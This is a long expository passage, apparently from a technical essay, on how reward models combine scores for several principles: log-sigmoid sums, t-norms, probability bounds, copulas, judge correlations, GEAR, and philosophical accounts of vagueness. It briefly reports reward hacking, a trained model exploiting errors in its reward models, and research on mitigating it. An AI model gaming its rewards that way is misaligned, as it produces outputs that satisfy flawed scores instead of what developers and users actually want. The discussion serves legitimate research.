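Wang and colleagues tested the method on PaLM-2-XXS, a small version of Google's PaLM 2 language model. They used two sets of human comparisons from Anthropic, about 44,000 for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They used half of each set to train a reward model with 220 million parameters, based on Google's T5, and the other half to train the language model.

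They optimized the combined reward with reinforcement learning, for 20,000 steps at each of several penalty strengths. They also used best-of-$k$ sampling, for values of $k$ up to 191. This method draws $k$ responses from the base model and keeps the one with the highest combined reward. It leaves the model unchanged, so its results depend on the quality of the reward and not on how well training works.

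The competing method was a weighted sum of raw rewards. Wang and colleagues tried helpfulness weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported the best, 0.5 for best-of-$k$ and 0.6 for reinforcement learning. For the log-sigmoid sum, they set lower references than in their single-principle experiments, because a response that has to do well on both principles is less likely to exceed the references too early. In best-of-$k$, the reference for each principle was the base model's estimated median reward. In reinforcement learning, they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile. They evaluated responses with a larger T5 model not used in the optimization, and counted a response as a win if its helpfulness and harmlessness rewards were both above the base model's medians.

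The log-sigmoid sum won more often under both methods. It was ahead even in best-of-$k$ and in lightly trained models, where there is little reward hacking (exploiting errors in the reward models). Wang and colleagues therefore credit this part of the gain to the sum acting as a logical "and". With heavier training, the raw sum's win rate fell and the gap widened. Plots of the two rewards showed that the log-sigmoid sum mostly produced responses with similar rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, while the raw sum often produced responses with a very high reward for one and a much lower reward for the other.

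A win requires a response to pass on both principles, which favours the log-sigmoid sum. In best-of-$k$, the pass marks were even set at the same level as the references. The experiment is good evidence that a developer who wants responses to pass on both principles should not add up raw rewards, but it is not evidence that a developer should want this. It also doesn't support the product over other kinds of "and", because Wang and colleagues did not test the minimum. The larger T5 model learned from the same comparisons as the reward models, so it may share some of their errors.

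Wang and colleagues also trained on one principle at a time, so there were no rewards to combine. The log-sigmoid reward again did better than the raw reward. It also made the model less likely to format answers as lists or tell users to consult a professional, both of which raw rewards encouraged.

For helpfulness, they tested the two parts of the method separately. Subtracting the reference's reward without applying the log-sigmoid function made no difference, as the theory predicts, because adding a constant to every reward for a prompt does not change the best distribution. Applying the log-sigmoid function with a reference reward of 0 for every prompt did worse than using raw rewards. A reference of 0 may be far too high for one prompt and far too low for another. If it is too high, the log-sigmoid function is almost a straight line and has little effect. If it is too low, the function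 is almost flat, so improving the response adds little to the transformed reward.

The log-sigmoid reward did less well in a later test with a single reward. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Gemma2-2B and had another language model compare the results with the model before reward training. Adjusted for length, the judge's preference for the trained model was only 0.1% with raw rewards, 48% with the log-sigmoid reward and 71% with a plain sigmoid reward, which omits the logarithm (the two sigmoid methods also used different references). The derivation makes the log-sigmoid reward the right choice only if the reward model's probabilities are correct and training reaches the best distribution, and neither is certain in practice.

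### What is random once the response is fixed

Response A has a harmlessness score of 0.40. Its wording is fixed, so it is not obvious what event has a probability of 0.40.

In Yang and Klein's method, the uncertainty is about text that the model has not yet written. Their predictor estimates whether an unfinished line will rhyme, which is easy to check once the line is complete. Wang and colleagues score complete responses, so the uncertainty in their method must have a different source.

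The paper defines "good" in two ways. In the introduction, a response is good if its reward is above a threshold. A fixed response has a fixed reward, so the probability that it is good is always 0 or 1, and the log-sigmoid function never appears. The theorems instead define a good response as one that beats the reference in a comparison whose outcome is random, with the probability given by the Bradley-Terry model.

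*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) explains where this randomness could come from. In the usual account, each response has a true reward, and each annotator adds a personal bias to it. If we draw an annotator at random, and the difference between their biases for two responses follows a logistic distribution, the sigmoid formula gives the exact probability of each choice. A's score of 0.40 then means that 40% of annotators would prefer it to the refusal. The same formula follows if the responses' values are fixed and the comparison itself is noisy. The score is then how often a judge would choose A if the comparison were repeated.

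Real disagreements fit the first account better. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. After the researchers excluded pairs with only ties or slight preferences, annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. More than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, style or an unclear request, rather than mistakes.

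If each score is the share of annotators who favour the response on that principle, the product is the chance that the response would win every comparison if we drew a new annotator for each principle. These comparisons are independent because the annotators are drawn separately. The chance that one person would favour the response on every principle may be different, and treating the product as that chance requires assuming that a person's judgements on different principles are independent.

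Either way, the reward model must be calibrated, meaning that among comparisons to which it gives a probability of 0.8, the response wins 80% of the time. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, found that more accurate reward models tend to be better calibrated, but not always, so a developer cannot rely on accuracy alone. Zhang and colleagues found that one leading reward model gave the higher-scoring response an average probability of 0.76 even in pairs that most annotators called a tie, compared with 0.84 where annotators agreed on a winner. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, scores tracked a judge's preferences up to about 0.8 and became less reliable above that.

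The logarithm makes some of these errors less important. Raising a score from 0.8 to 1 adds only 0.22 to the sum, so training gains little from pushing scores into the unreliable range. Errors in low scores matter much more. A reward model that gives 0.10 instead of the correct 0.02 makes the sum too high by 1.61.

The derivation assumes that every principle applies, and its probabilities represent uncertainty only about how the judgments will turn out. They are not credences in moral theories, since an annotator can compare two responses for harmlessness without deciding whether harmlessness matters. The derivation therefore supports the joint-satisfaction reading.

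### Changing the references instead of the weights

Wang and colleagues add the log-sigmoid rewards without weights because they see no clear motivation or interpretation for them. Giving a principle a weight of $w$ replaces its score $s$ with $s^w$. A weight of 2 can stand for two independent judgments that must both be favourable, but a weight of 0.3 has no such meaning. Yang and Klein likewise note that multiplying a predictor's output by a constant could strengthen its requirement, but they choose not to do this because it departs from Bayes' rule.

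Wang and colleagues adjust the balance between principles by changing the references. In the drain example, C has the highest product. Lowering the harmlessness reference by one reward point gives A the highest product, 0.582 against C's 0.496. Raising it by three points instead puts B narrowly ahead, 0.0510 to 0.0503.

A weight can make the sum more sensitive to a principle than any reference can. When a response's reward on a principle rises slightly, the sum rises by $1 - s_i$ times as much. A stricter reference lowers $s_i$, which brings this rate closer to 1 but never above it, whereas a weight of 10 could raise the rate almost to 10.

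If the sum is read as the log-probability that a response meets every principle, it is reasonable not to weight the principles. If a response must be both honest and harmless, the two principles are equally required, though one may set a higher standard. A developer who thinks style matters little can set a style reference that almost any response beats. But the reference then has to reflect both what counts as good style and how much style matters, so two developers who agree on the first but disagree on the second would have to define good style differently.

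The lack of weights is a more serious problem for the uncertainty reading, because credences are weights and the formula has no place for them. Changing a reference changes how good a response must be by a theory's standard, not how likely the theory is to be correct. Suppose exactly one of three theories is correct, and $s_i$ is the probability that a response is good by the standard of theory $i$. The probability that the response is good by the standard of the correct theory is then

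$$\sum_i c_i\, s_i$$

This is a weighted average, like the standard rule for moral uncertainty. The product instead gives the probability that the response is good by the standards of all three theories, including the two that are false.

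## What happens when judgments on different principles are not independent

If judgments on different principles are not independent, the scores only bound the probability that a response meets every principle. The minimum t-norm gives the upper bound and the Łukasiewicz t-norm gives the lower bound.

Suppose ten raters judge a response on ten principles, and nine approve on each principle, so that every score is 0.9. With these same scores, the probability that a randomly chosen rater approves on all ten principles can be 0.9 or 0, depending on who objects. It is 0.9 if the same rater objects every time, because the other nine approve on everything. It is 0 if each rater objects on a different principle, because nobody approves on everything.

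### The highest and lowest possible probability

A response that meets every principle also meets the hardest one. The probability of meeting them all therefore can't exceed the lowest score.

The lower limit comes from counting failures. A response falls short of the full set when it fails at least one principle. The probability of that is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities, $\sum_i (1-s_i)$, because the sum counts overlapping failures more than once. Subtracting it from 1 gives the lower limit, with 0 as a floor:

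$$\max\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n s_i-(n-1),\;0\Big)\;\le\; P(G_1=1,\dots,G_n=1)\;\le\;\min_i s_i$$

Statisticians call these the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, although George Boole had already given both limits in 1854.

The upper limit is reached when judgments are nested, so that whatever passes the hardest principle passes the rest. For example, an answer judged safe for children to read will usually also be judged safe for adults. The lower limit is reached when failures overlap as little as possible. For example, some raters might find an answer too long and others might find it incomplete, but none make both complaints. If the judgments are independent, the result is the product, which always lies between the two limits.

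| Principles, each scored 0.9 | Nested (minimum) | Independent (product) | Least overlap (Łukasiewicz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.590 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.349 | 0 |

With two principles and high scores, the assumption about dependence hardly changes the probability of meeting both, but with ten principles the scores alone barely constrain the probability of meeting them all.

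Lower scores also widen the range. In the drain example, the probability of meeting all three principles is between 0.30 and 0.40 for A, 0.10 and 0.70 for B, and 0.24 and 0.60 for C. B is the most likely to meet all three if judgments are nested, C if they are independent, and A if failures overlap as little as possible. A developer who knew nothing about the dependence and wanted the highest guaranteed probability would pick A, despite its poor harmlessness score.

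So all three t-norms can be ordinary probabilities. The formula alone doesn't show whether a developer who takes the minimum is combining degrees of satisfaction with Gödel's "and" or estimating a probability on the assumption that judgments are nested.

Dependence also explains why "x and x" can equal either $x$ or $x^2$ when the scores are probabilities. Two copies of one judgment always agree, so the probability that both hold is $x$. If the two judgments are independent, they can disagree, and the probability that both hold is $x^2$.

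### Copulas

A copula is a function that turns separate probabilities into a joint probability by specifying how the events depend on each other. Abe Sklar, who helped settle the axioms for t-norms, introduced the term in 1959.

To see how a copula works, imagine drawing a number $U_i$ between 0 and 1 for each principle, with every value equally likely. The response passes principle $i$ if $U_i \le s_i$, which happens with probability $s_i$. The probability that it passes them all is then

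$$P(U_1\le s_1,\dots,U_n\le s_n)=C(s_1,\dots,s_n)$$

where $C$ is the copula. Using one draw for every principle gives the minimum, and drawing each number separately gives the product. For two principles, setting $U_2 = 1-U_1$ gives Łukasiewicz, because a draw that is strict on one principle is then lenient on the other. Three numbers can't all be opposites of one another, so no copula matches the Łukasiewicz t-norm for every set of three or more scores. For any particular set of scores, though, some pattern of failures does reach the lower limit.

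Some other rules for "and" can't be read as probabilities in this way. The drastic product turns two scores of 0.9 into 0, although the joint probability must be at least 0.8. The geometric mean can exceed the upper limit, which is the smaller of the two scores.

### When one rater judges every principle

Raters who differ in how lenient they are create dependence even if each of them judges every principle separately. Suppose half the raters accept everything, and the other half accept a response on each principle with probability 0.8, independently. Each score is then $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.9$. The probability that a randomly chosen rater accepts the response on all $n$ principles is

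$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8^n$$

If half of raters are lenient and accept a response on every principle, and the other half accept it on each principle independently with probability 0.8, the overall acceptance rate on each principle is 0.9. The probability that a randomly chosen rater accepts the response on all principles is 0.82 for two principles and 0.554 for ten, while the product of the acceptance rates is 0.81 and 0.349. The product is too low because a rater who accepts the response on one principle is more likely to be lenient, and therefore to accept it on the others too.

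A check on pairs of principles could easily miss this. For two yes-or-no judgments with correlation $\rho$,

$$P(\text{both}) = s_1 s_2 + \rho\sqrt{s_1(1-s_1)\,s_2(1-s_2)}$$

In this example $\rho$ is only 0.11, and the product is off by one percentage point for two principles and by 20 points for ten.

The product, 0.349, is still correct if a developer asks a new rater about each principle, but 0.554 is the relevant figure if the developer wants individual users to find an answer acceptable in every respect.

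Dependence can also change which response ranks first. Suppose half the raters accept B and C on every principle, and the others judge each principle independently, at rates that reproduce the scores in the drain example. The probability of acceptance on all three principles is then 0.532 for B and 0.529 for C, so B ranks narrowly above C, which has the highest product. A's probability can't exceed 0.4, because only 40% of raters accept it on harmlessness.

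The product can also be too high. Suppose half the raters always accept an answer as helpful but accept it as harmless with probability 0.8, and the other half do the reverse. Both scores are again 0.9, so the product is 0.81, but the joint probability is 0.8, the lowest possible with those scores.

### Correlated scores from language model judges

Human raters often don't judge each principle independently. A good general impression of an essay tends to raise its marks on every criterion, which psychologists call the halo effect. Developers now often use language models as judges, and several recent studies have looked for the same effect in them.

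*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest correlations. Four language-model judges compared answers on five criteria: correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Most pairs of criteria had a rank correlation above 0.93. The judges scored all five criteria in one pass. Scoring them one at a time changed the scores considerably but not the ranking of the tested models.

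These are correlations across different responses, so they don't refute the independence assumption. A capable model may write answers that are more correct, more complete and better in style, and an accurate judge's scores for those qualities would then be correlated.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to separate the two explanations. Twelve language models marked 977 Brazilian exam essays on five competencies. The raw correlations between competencies averaged between 0.48 and 0.79, depending on the judge, but Sunkavalli warns that most of this reflects real differences between writers. After fitting a statistical model to account for essay quality, judge severity and competency difficulty, Sunkavalli found that the residual correlations averaged 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. If yes-or-no judgments had a correlation of 0.26, two principles each scored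 at 0.9 would have a joint probability of about 0.83, instead of 0.81 under independence.

Asking about each competency in a separate call roughly halved the leftover correlation, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16 in six cheaper models. When Sunkavalli compared model judges with trained human raters on the same English essays, no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two humans. He regards the comparison as unresolved because the estimates depend heavily on how one fits the statistical model.

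*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) comes closer to testing the independence assumption by holding the response fixed and changing which other criteria appear in the prompt. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, judged medical conversations first one criterion at a time and then with up to ten together. The two methods gave the same verdict on 89% of individual criteria, but the full set of verdicts matched for only 36% of the conversations. Random noise explains little of this, since repeated evaluations agreed at least 98% of the time. The verdict on one criterion therefore depends partly on which others are in the prompt. This differs slightly from statistical dependence, which would require the outcome of one judgment to change the probability of another.

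A judge that almost always repeats its verdict gives each criterion a probability near 0 or 1, and all t-norms give the same result at exactly 0 and 1. Dependence therefore affects the product only when verdicts vary substantially, for instance between judges or users.

Two other studies found much weaker correlations. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026), five language models scored business reports with a separate prompt for each dimension. Correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.21 among the three dimensions of clarity and from −0.11 to 0.09 among the three dimensions of usefulness. *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025) reports that most pairs of dimensions had near-zero correlations when a language model rated 2,000 pieces of feedback to students, but several dimensions were positively correlated when people rated 200 pieces. By contrast, the scores for 210 attempts at consulting tasks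 in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) suggest that five criteria measure only two or three underlying qualities.

Using a different judge for each principle may not restore independence, because different models make many of the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models from three companies with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities and writes no text. On the cases where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its error, against the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For a second classifier, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a judge often passes a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Both results suggest that switching judges gives less independence than one might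 expect, but they concern judgments of the same question or criterion, so they don't measure dependence between principles.

Separate reward models avoid interference between criteria because each model scores the response without seeing the other principles, but this doesn't make people's judgments independent. Researchers could test independence directly by having many people judge the same response on every principle, then comparing the share who accept it on all of them with the product of the shares who accept it on each one. None of these studies includes that comparison. Their results make exact independence unlikely, but they don't provide a correction that a developer could apply.

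### GEAR: criteria that depend on other criteria

Some judgments depend on each other because of what the criteria mean. An answer shouldn't get much credit for citing evidence if its facts are wrong, and a penalty for leaving out a medical warning makes sense only if the answer gives medical advice. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds such links into the reward with a method called GEAR (Graphical Event Aggregation for Rubric rewards).

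GEAR treats each criterion as a yes-or-no event, and a judge estimates its probability $p_i$. A graph, prepared in advance for each prompt, links a criterion to its "parents", the criteria it depends on. GEAR then discounts the probability according to how likely the response is to meet each parent:

$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j\in \text{Pa}(i)} \big(\hat q_j + (1-\hat q_j)\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

Here $\text{Pa}(i)$ is the set of parents of criterion $i$, and $\hat q_j$ is the already discounted probability of parent $j$. The retention factor $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of criterion $i$'s probability that remains if the response fails parent $j$. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when the criterion applies only if the parent holds.

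Suppose an answer has a 0.9 probability of using evidence well but only a 0.4 probability of having its facts right. If correct facts are a strong prerequisite for using evidence well, with a retention factor of 0.2, the discounted probability of using evidence well is $0.9 \times (0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.2) = 0.468$. With a weak prerequisite, whose retention factor is 0.6, it is 0.684, and with a retention factor of 0 it is 0.36.

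The last figure is $0.9 \times 0.4$. This product doesn't require independence, because the formula defines $p_i$ as the probability of meeting the criterion given that the response meets its parent, and multiplying that by the parent's probability always gives the probability of both. The same method works for the lenient and strict raters. Of those who accept a response on the first principle, 91.1% also accept it on the second, so the joint probability is $0.9 \times 0.911 = 0.82$. A developer could extend this to any number of principles, but would need the same people to judge all of them. GEAR doesn't collect such data. Its judge scores each criterion separately, so $p_i$ may not be the conditional probability the formula requires.

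When a criterion has several parents, the formula still multiplies their factors as if the parents were independent. This affects the 30% of dependent criteria that have more than one parent.

GEAR's final reward is a weighted sum:

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\hat q_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is a criterion's weight, negative for faults. It is therefore not a conjunction. If no other criterion depends on the one that a response fails, the response loses only the credit for that criterion. A sum also doesn't need the joint probability of all the criteria. Ten principles scored at 0.9 give an average of nine principles met, whether the failures coincide or not.

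Lv and colleagues trained two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and changed only how the reward combined the criteria. They compared GEAR with a flat weighted sum and with hard gating, which uses the same graph but gives a criterion no credit at all if the response fails its parent. The benchmarks cover medical conversations (HealthBench-500), long-form writing (WritingBench) and legal reasoning (PLawBench). The scores are averages over three training runs:

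| Model and benchmark | Flat sum | Hard gating | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, HealthBench-500 | 56.7 | 54.6 | 62.9 |
| Qwen, WritingBench | 74.1 | 72.5 | 79.6 |
| Qwen, PLawBench | 68.4 | 65.0 | 75.2 |
| Llama, HealthBench-500 | 54.1 | 53.0 | 62.5 |
| Llama, WritingBench | 76.2 | 72.7 | 82.4 |
| Llama, PLawBench | 69.5 | 66.7 | 76.9 |

GEAR did best in every comparison, and hard gating did worse than ignoring the links. Lv and colleagues suggest that hard gating removes deserved credit whenever the judge wrongly fails a parent. It also matters what the links connect. With randomly rewired links, Qwen scored 55.8 on HealthBench-500, slightly below the flat sum.

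Part of GEAR's gain comes from telling the judge which criteria depend on others. When Lv and colleagues wrote each prerequisite into the text of the criterion but kept the flat sum, the average over both models and all three benchmarks rose from 66.5 to 70.2, more than half the way to GEAR's 73.3. A developer who can't build a dependency graph could therefore get much of the benefit by stating prerequisites in the criteria.

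They also tried other ways to combine several parents. With Qwen, the product averaged 72.6, the geometric mean 70.5, the arithmetic mean 69.4 and the most favourable parent alone 68.8. These results favour a strict "and" among prerequisites, but the minimum wasn't tested in this comparison. The comparison also concerns only the discount within a sum, so it doesn't show whether the whole reward should be a conjunction.

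## What a score of 0.7 can mean: degree, probability or credence

GEAR's judge outputs probabilities, while the fulfillment numbers in El Mabsout and colleagues' logic are degrees of success. Both run from 0 to 1, so a 0.7 on its own could be either, or it could be someone's credence in a theory. The right way to compute "and" depends on which of the three it is.

### Fairly honest, probably honest, and honest on one theory

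Consider three more answers about the blocked drain, each with an honesty score of 0.7.

One response is accurate except that it overstates how well baking soda and vinegar work. A reader who had checked every sentence would call it fairly honest. Its score of 0.7 is a degree of satisfaction, and further checking would not change it.

Another answer cites a test in which the recommended method cleared nine drains in ten. The answer is honest if the test took place and dishonest if it was made up. A reader who has seen many such figures thinks there is a 70% chance that this one is real. That is the probability that the answer satisfies the honesty criterion, and it would become 1 or 0 if the reader looked up the test.

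The last answer contains only true statements but doesn't mention that the recommended cleaner can damage old pipes. It is honest if honesty only forbids falsehoods, and dishonest if honesty also requires telling users what they would want to know. Someone who is 70% confident that honesty only forbids falsehoods has a credence of 0.7 in that theory. This credence describes the person's confidence in the theory, so it stays the same whichever answer they read.

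Combining credences in rival theories with "and" makes little sense. Two rival theories can't both be correct, so the probability of both being correct is 0. Yet for credences of 0.7 and 0.3, the minimum is 0.3 and the product is 0.21. Credences instead weight what each theory recommends.

A Bradley-Terry score for honesty is the probability that a response is honest, provided that beating the reference response counts as being honest. Even if raters split 70 to 30 because they hold different theories of honesty, the score measures how they vote, not how confident anyone is in a theory.

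The score is a poor measure of degree. If a response and its reference are both completely honest, raters have no reason to prefer either, so the score is 0.5 although the response's degree of honesty is 1. If the reference contains one small, obvious exaggeration and the response doesn't, nearly every rater may prefer the response, so the score would be close to 1 although the two hardly differ in honesty.

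A developer who wants degrees therefore needs people's ratings of degree, on a scale whose ends mean "not at all honest" and "completely honest". Zimmermann (2001), in *Fuzzy Set Theory—and Its Applications*, describes how to get from such ratings to a formula. He supposes that people decide how well "old man" fits someone by comparing the man's age $x$ with a standard $b$, and arrives at the degree

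$$\mu(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(x-b)}}$$

where $a$ sets how steeply the degree rises with age. This is the same sigmoid curve that turns rewards into scores, with age in place of the reward and the standard in place of the reference. The difference lies in the data. Zimmermann fitted $a$ and $b$ to ratings of how well the description fits, whereas developers fit reward models to choices between two responses. Someone could collect ratings of how honest many responses are and fit the curve that converts rewards into those ratings.

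The rating question would need careful wording. Alxatib and Pelletier warn in *The Psychology of Vagueness* that people offered answers besides "true" and "false" may read the options as "completely true", "completely false" and "somewhere in between", or as statements of how sure they are. A rater who moves an honesty slider to 0.7 might likewise mean "fairly honest" or "probably honest".

### Why probabilities of the parts are not enough

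A rule for "and" is compositional if the number for "A and B" depends only on the numbers for A and B. All t-norms are compositional. Dubois and Prade argue in *Can We Enforce Full Compositionality in Uncertainty Calculi?* (1994) that such rules suit degrees of truth, which belong to gradual statements like "this man is tall", but cannot suit degrees of uncertainty about statements that are either true or false.

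A short proof shows why. Let A be the statement that the drain test took place, with probability 0.5. "A and A" means the same as A, so its probability is 0.5. "A and not A" is impossible, so its probability is 0. But "not A" also has probability 0.5, so a compositional rule $f$ would have to satisfy both

$$f(0.5,\,0.5)=0.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(0.5,\,0.5)=0$$

No function can do that.

The same problem arises for other probabilities. Suppose A has a probability $x$ of at most 0.5, so that "not A" has a probability $1-x$ at least as large. If $f$ never falls when one of its inputs rises, then $f(x,1-x)\ge f(x,x)=x$. Since "A and not A" is impossible, $f(x,1-x)$ must be 0, so $x$ must be 0 too. The rule could therefore handle only statements that are certainly true or certainly false. Dubois and Prade's later paper, *Possibility theory, probability theory and multiple-valued logics* (2001),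 extends the conclusion to every way of measuring belief: a compositional measure either reduces to plain true and false or can express very little.

The minimum, product and Łukasiewicz t-norms each give the right probability of a conjunction for one kind of dependence between events. When both inputs are 0.5, the minimum is right for "A and A" (0.5), Łukasiewicz for "A and not A" (0), and the product for two independent coin tosses both landing heads (0.25).

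Degrees of truth avoid this conclusion only because fuzzy logic rejects one of the proof's premises. With the minimum, "A and not A" can be half true. With Łukasiewicz conjunction, "A and not A" always has a truth value of 0, but "A and A" can be less true than A. The computer scientist Charles Elkan argued in 1993 that fuzzy logic reduces to ordinary logic, and Dubois and Prade reply that his notion of equivalence between fuzzy statements was too strong.

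Developers rarely give a model a principle and its exact negation, but some pairs of principles are nearly opposed. Suppose a response scores 0.5 for being brief and 0.5 for being thorough. If the scores are probabilities, and every rater who finds the response brief also finds it too thin, the probability that a rater finds it both brief and thorough is 0. If they are degrees, "half brief and half thorough" sensibly describes a middling answer, and a combined score of 0.5 is defensible.

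### Tall and not tall

Philosophers disagree about whether degrees of truth are compositional. MacFarlane's *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe* adapts a test case from Rosanna Keefe. Suppose "Tek is tall" has degree 0.5, and "Tim is tall" has degree 0.4 because Tim is slightly shorter. Under the minimum rule, "Tim is tall and Tek is tall" has degree 0.4. "Tek is not tall" also has degree 0.5, so "Tim is tall and Tek is not tall" has degree 0.4 too. But because Tim is shorter than Tek, no cutoff for tallness could make Tim tall and Tek not tall.

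Dorothy Edgington, a British philosopher, defends degrees of truth that avoid this result. She calls them verities, to distinguish them from degrees of confidence, and holds that they obey the rules of probability. Write $v(A)$ for the verity of A, and $v(B \mid A)$ for the verity B would have if we decided to count A as true. Then

$$v(A \text{ and } B) = v(A)\, v(B \mid A)$$

Anyone who counts Tim as tall must also count Tek as tall, so "Tim is tall and Tek is tall" has verity 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. "Tim is tall and Tek is not tall" has verity 0.4 × 0 = 0, and "Tek is tall and not tall" also has verity 0.

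Verities are not compositional, because the verity of a conjunction depends on $v(B \mid A)$, which the separate verities of A and B don't determine. If two statements are unrelated, deciding that one is true doesn't change the other's verity, and the formula becomes the product. So a developer who is sure that the scores are degrees can still have a reason to multiply them. Multiplying also fits the intuition that falling short on two principles is worse than falling short on one.

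Ordinary speakers' judgments sometimes fit the minimum better than Edgington's criticism of it suggests. Cremers and Kalvelyte (2024), in *An Empirical Comparison of Semantics for Quantified Vague Sentences*, cite experiments by Alxatib and Pelletier and by David Ripley in which people found "Mary is tall and not tall" moderately acceptable when Mary was a borderline case, which roughly matches the minimum's 0.5. But if two lamps give off an identical light on the border of red, the claim that the left one is red and the right one is not seems plainly false, yet the minimum also makes it half true.

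Each side has an explanation for the example that counts against its view. Defenders of fuzzy degrees reply that a sentence like the one about the lamps can never be very true, so nobody would have a reason to assert it. Their opponents say that people who accept "tall and not tall" are commenting on the word "tall" rather than describing Mary. Cremers and Kalvelyte consider the dispute unsettled.

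They also prove that the minimum can follow from probability theory. Suppose a person counts as tall above one exact but unknown height. Two people are both tall if the shorter one is above that height, so the probability that both are tall is the lower of their separate probabilities. These are the nested judgments discussed earlier. The proof requires a shared cutoff. With two different adjectives, such as "tall" and "rich", the cutoffs are presumably unrelated, and the probability that both apply is the product of the separate probabilities. Honesty and harmlessness are more like "tall and rich" than like two people's heights.

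### Two kinds of partial belief

Stephen Schiffer argues in *The Things We Mean* (2003) that people can partly believe something in two ways. In standard partial belief they are unsure of the facts, while in vagueness-related partial belief they may know all the relevant facts and still feel inclined both to accept and to reject the claim.

The two kinds of belief differ in how "and" works, as MacFarlane illustrates with a pair of coins. If both are fair and about to be tossed, one should believe to degree 0.25 that coin A will land heads and coin B tails. Now suppose that coin A is borderline shiny and coin B borderline old, and that after a good look one half-believes each description. Believing to degree 0.5 that A is shiny and B is old doesn't seem irrational. Nor does it seem irrational to believe that Harry is bald, thin and nice about as firmly as one believes that he is bald. Schiffer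 accordingly uses the minimum for vagueness-related belief and the product for standard belief in independent claims. (He takes the minimum from Łukasiewicz's logic, which has a second "and" besides the t-norm that bears Łukasiewicz's name.)

Wright (2006), in *Vagueness-related Partial Belief and the Constitution of Borderline Cases*, sharpens the contrast by applying both kinds of belief to one man. In his example, someone plucks out Tom Cruise's hairs one by one while Cruise steadily gains weight. An onlooker thinks it 60% likely that he weighs more than 220 pounds and 60% likely that he has fewer than 7,000 hairs. If the two are independent, the onlooker should put the chance of both at 36%, and so reject the combined claim while leaning towards each part. The onlooker may also lean slightly towards "Tom is fat" and "Tom is bald", which are both borderline by now. Wright sees nothing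 irrational in leaning just as far towards "Tom is fat and bald", since he holds that beliefs about vague claims need not "multiply down".

Wright also describes a way to tell the two apart. As shorter and shorter soldiers march past, an observer becomes less willing to call them tall, but not for lack of evidence, since measuring the soldiers would not help the observer decide. Developers could likewise ask whether more evidence would change an honesty score of 0.7. The score is a probability if a fact-checker with unlimited time would move it to 0 or 1, and a degree if the fact-checker would leave it at 0.7.

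Incomplete definitions, as well as vagueness, can produce partial beliefs that shouldn't be multiplied to get the belief in their conjunction. Wright adapts Schiffer's invented word "schmadult", whose whole definition is that people who have reached a certain age in their twenties are schmadults and people under 17 are not. He adds "schmall", which applies to people under five foot six and not to people over six feet. Neither definition settles the case of a 19-year-old who is five foot ten. Someone who partially believes that he is a schmadult and partially believes that he is schmall would hardly believe the conjunction less than either part. Written principles for language models can have similar gaps, where their writers decided the clear cases and never considered the rest.

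In his reply, Wright mainly disputes Schiffer's further claim that a borderline case is just a case that produces this kind of belief. Wright argues that if the meaning of "bald" makes people react that way, then vagueness causes the reaction and can't consist in it. If it doesn't, people could react that way to any claim. A neurological disorder, for example, might make someone have this reaction to the claim that it will snow tomorrow. This argument doesn't affect the conjunction rule, but it does mean that one can't identify a vague claim just by how people feel about it.

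MacFarlane's second objection concerns claims that are uncertain and vague at once. John doesn't know how many hairs Frank has, and some of the possible numbers would make Frank borderline bald. He is unsure of Mary's height in the same way. Schiffer divides John's belief in each claim into four parts, which must add up to 1, and gives rules for combining them. MacFarlane applies the rules:

| Claim | Standard belief, true | Standard belief, false | Vague belief, true | Vague belief, false | Sum |
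|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank is bald | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| Mary is tall | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Frank is bald and Mary is tall | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.97 |

The last row should add up to 1 but doesn't, so the rules conflict. MacFarlane still finds the distinction between the two kinds of belief compelling, and asks for a better theory of how they interact.

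One consistent method is to find the degree of the whole statement in each possible case and then average over the cases, weighted by their chances. Take the statement "Frank is bald and Mary is tall". John thinks Frank may be bald to degree 0.5, 0.8, 1 or 0, with chances of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. Mary may be tall to the same four degrees, with chances of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. If the two are independent, taking the minimum in each of the sixteen combinations and then averaging gives 0.367. Averaging first gives 0.59 for Frank and 0.56 for Mary, and the minimum of these is 0.56, about 50% higher.

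If each reward model outputs its best estimate of a degree, the minimum of the estimates is never lower than the expected minimum and is usually higher, so responses whose degrees are uncertain score higher than they should. The product has no such bias when the uncertainties are independent. In this example, it is 0.330 whether one averages before or after multiplying.

### Two facts in court

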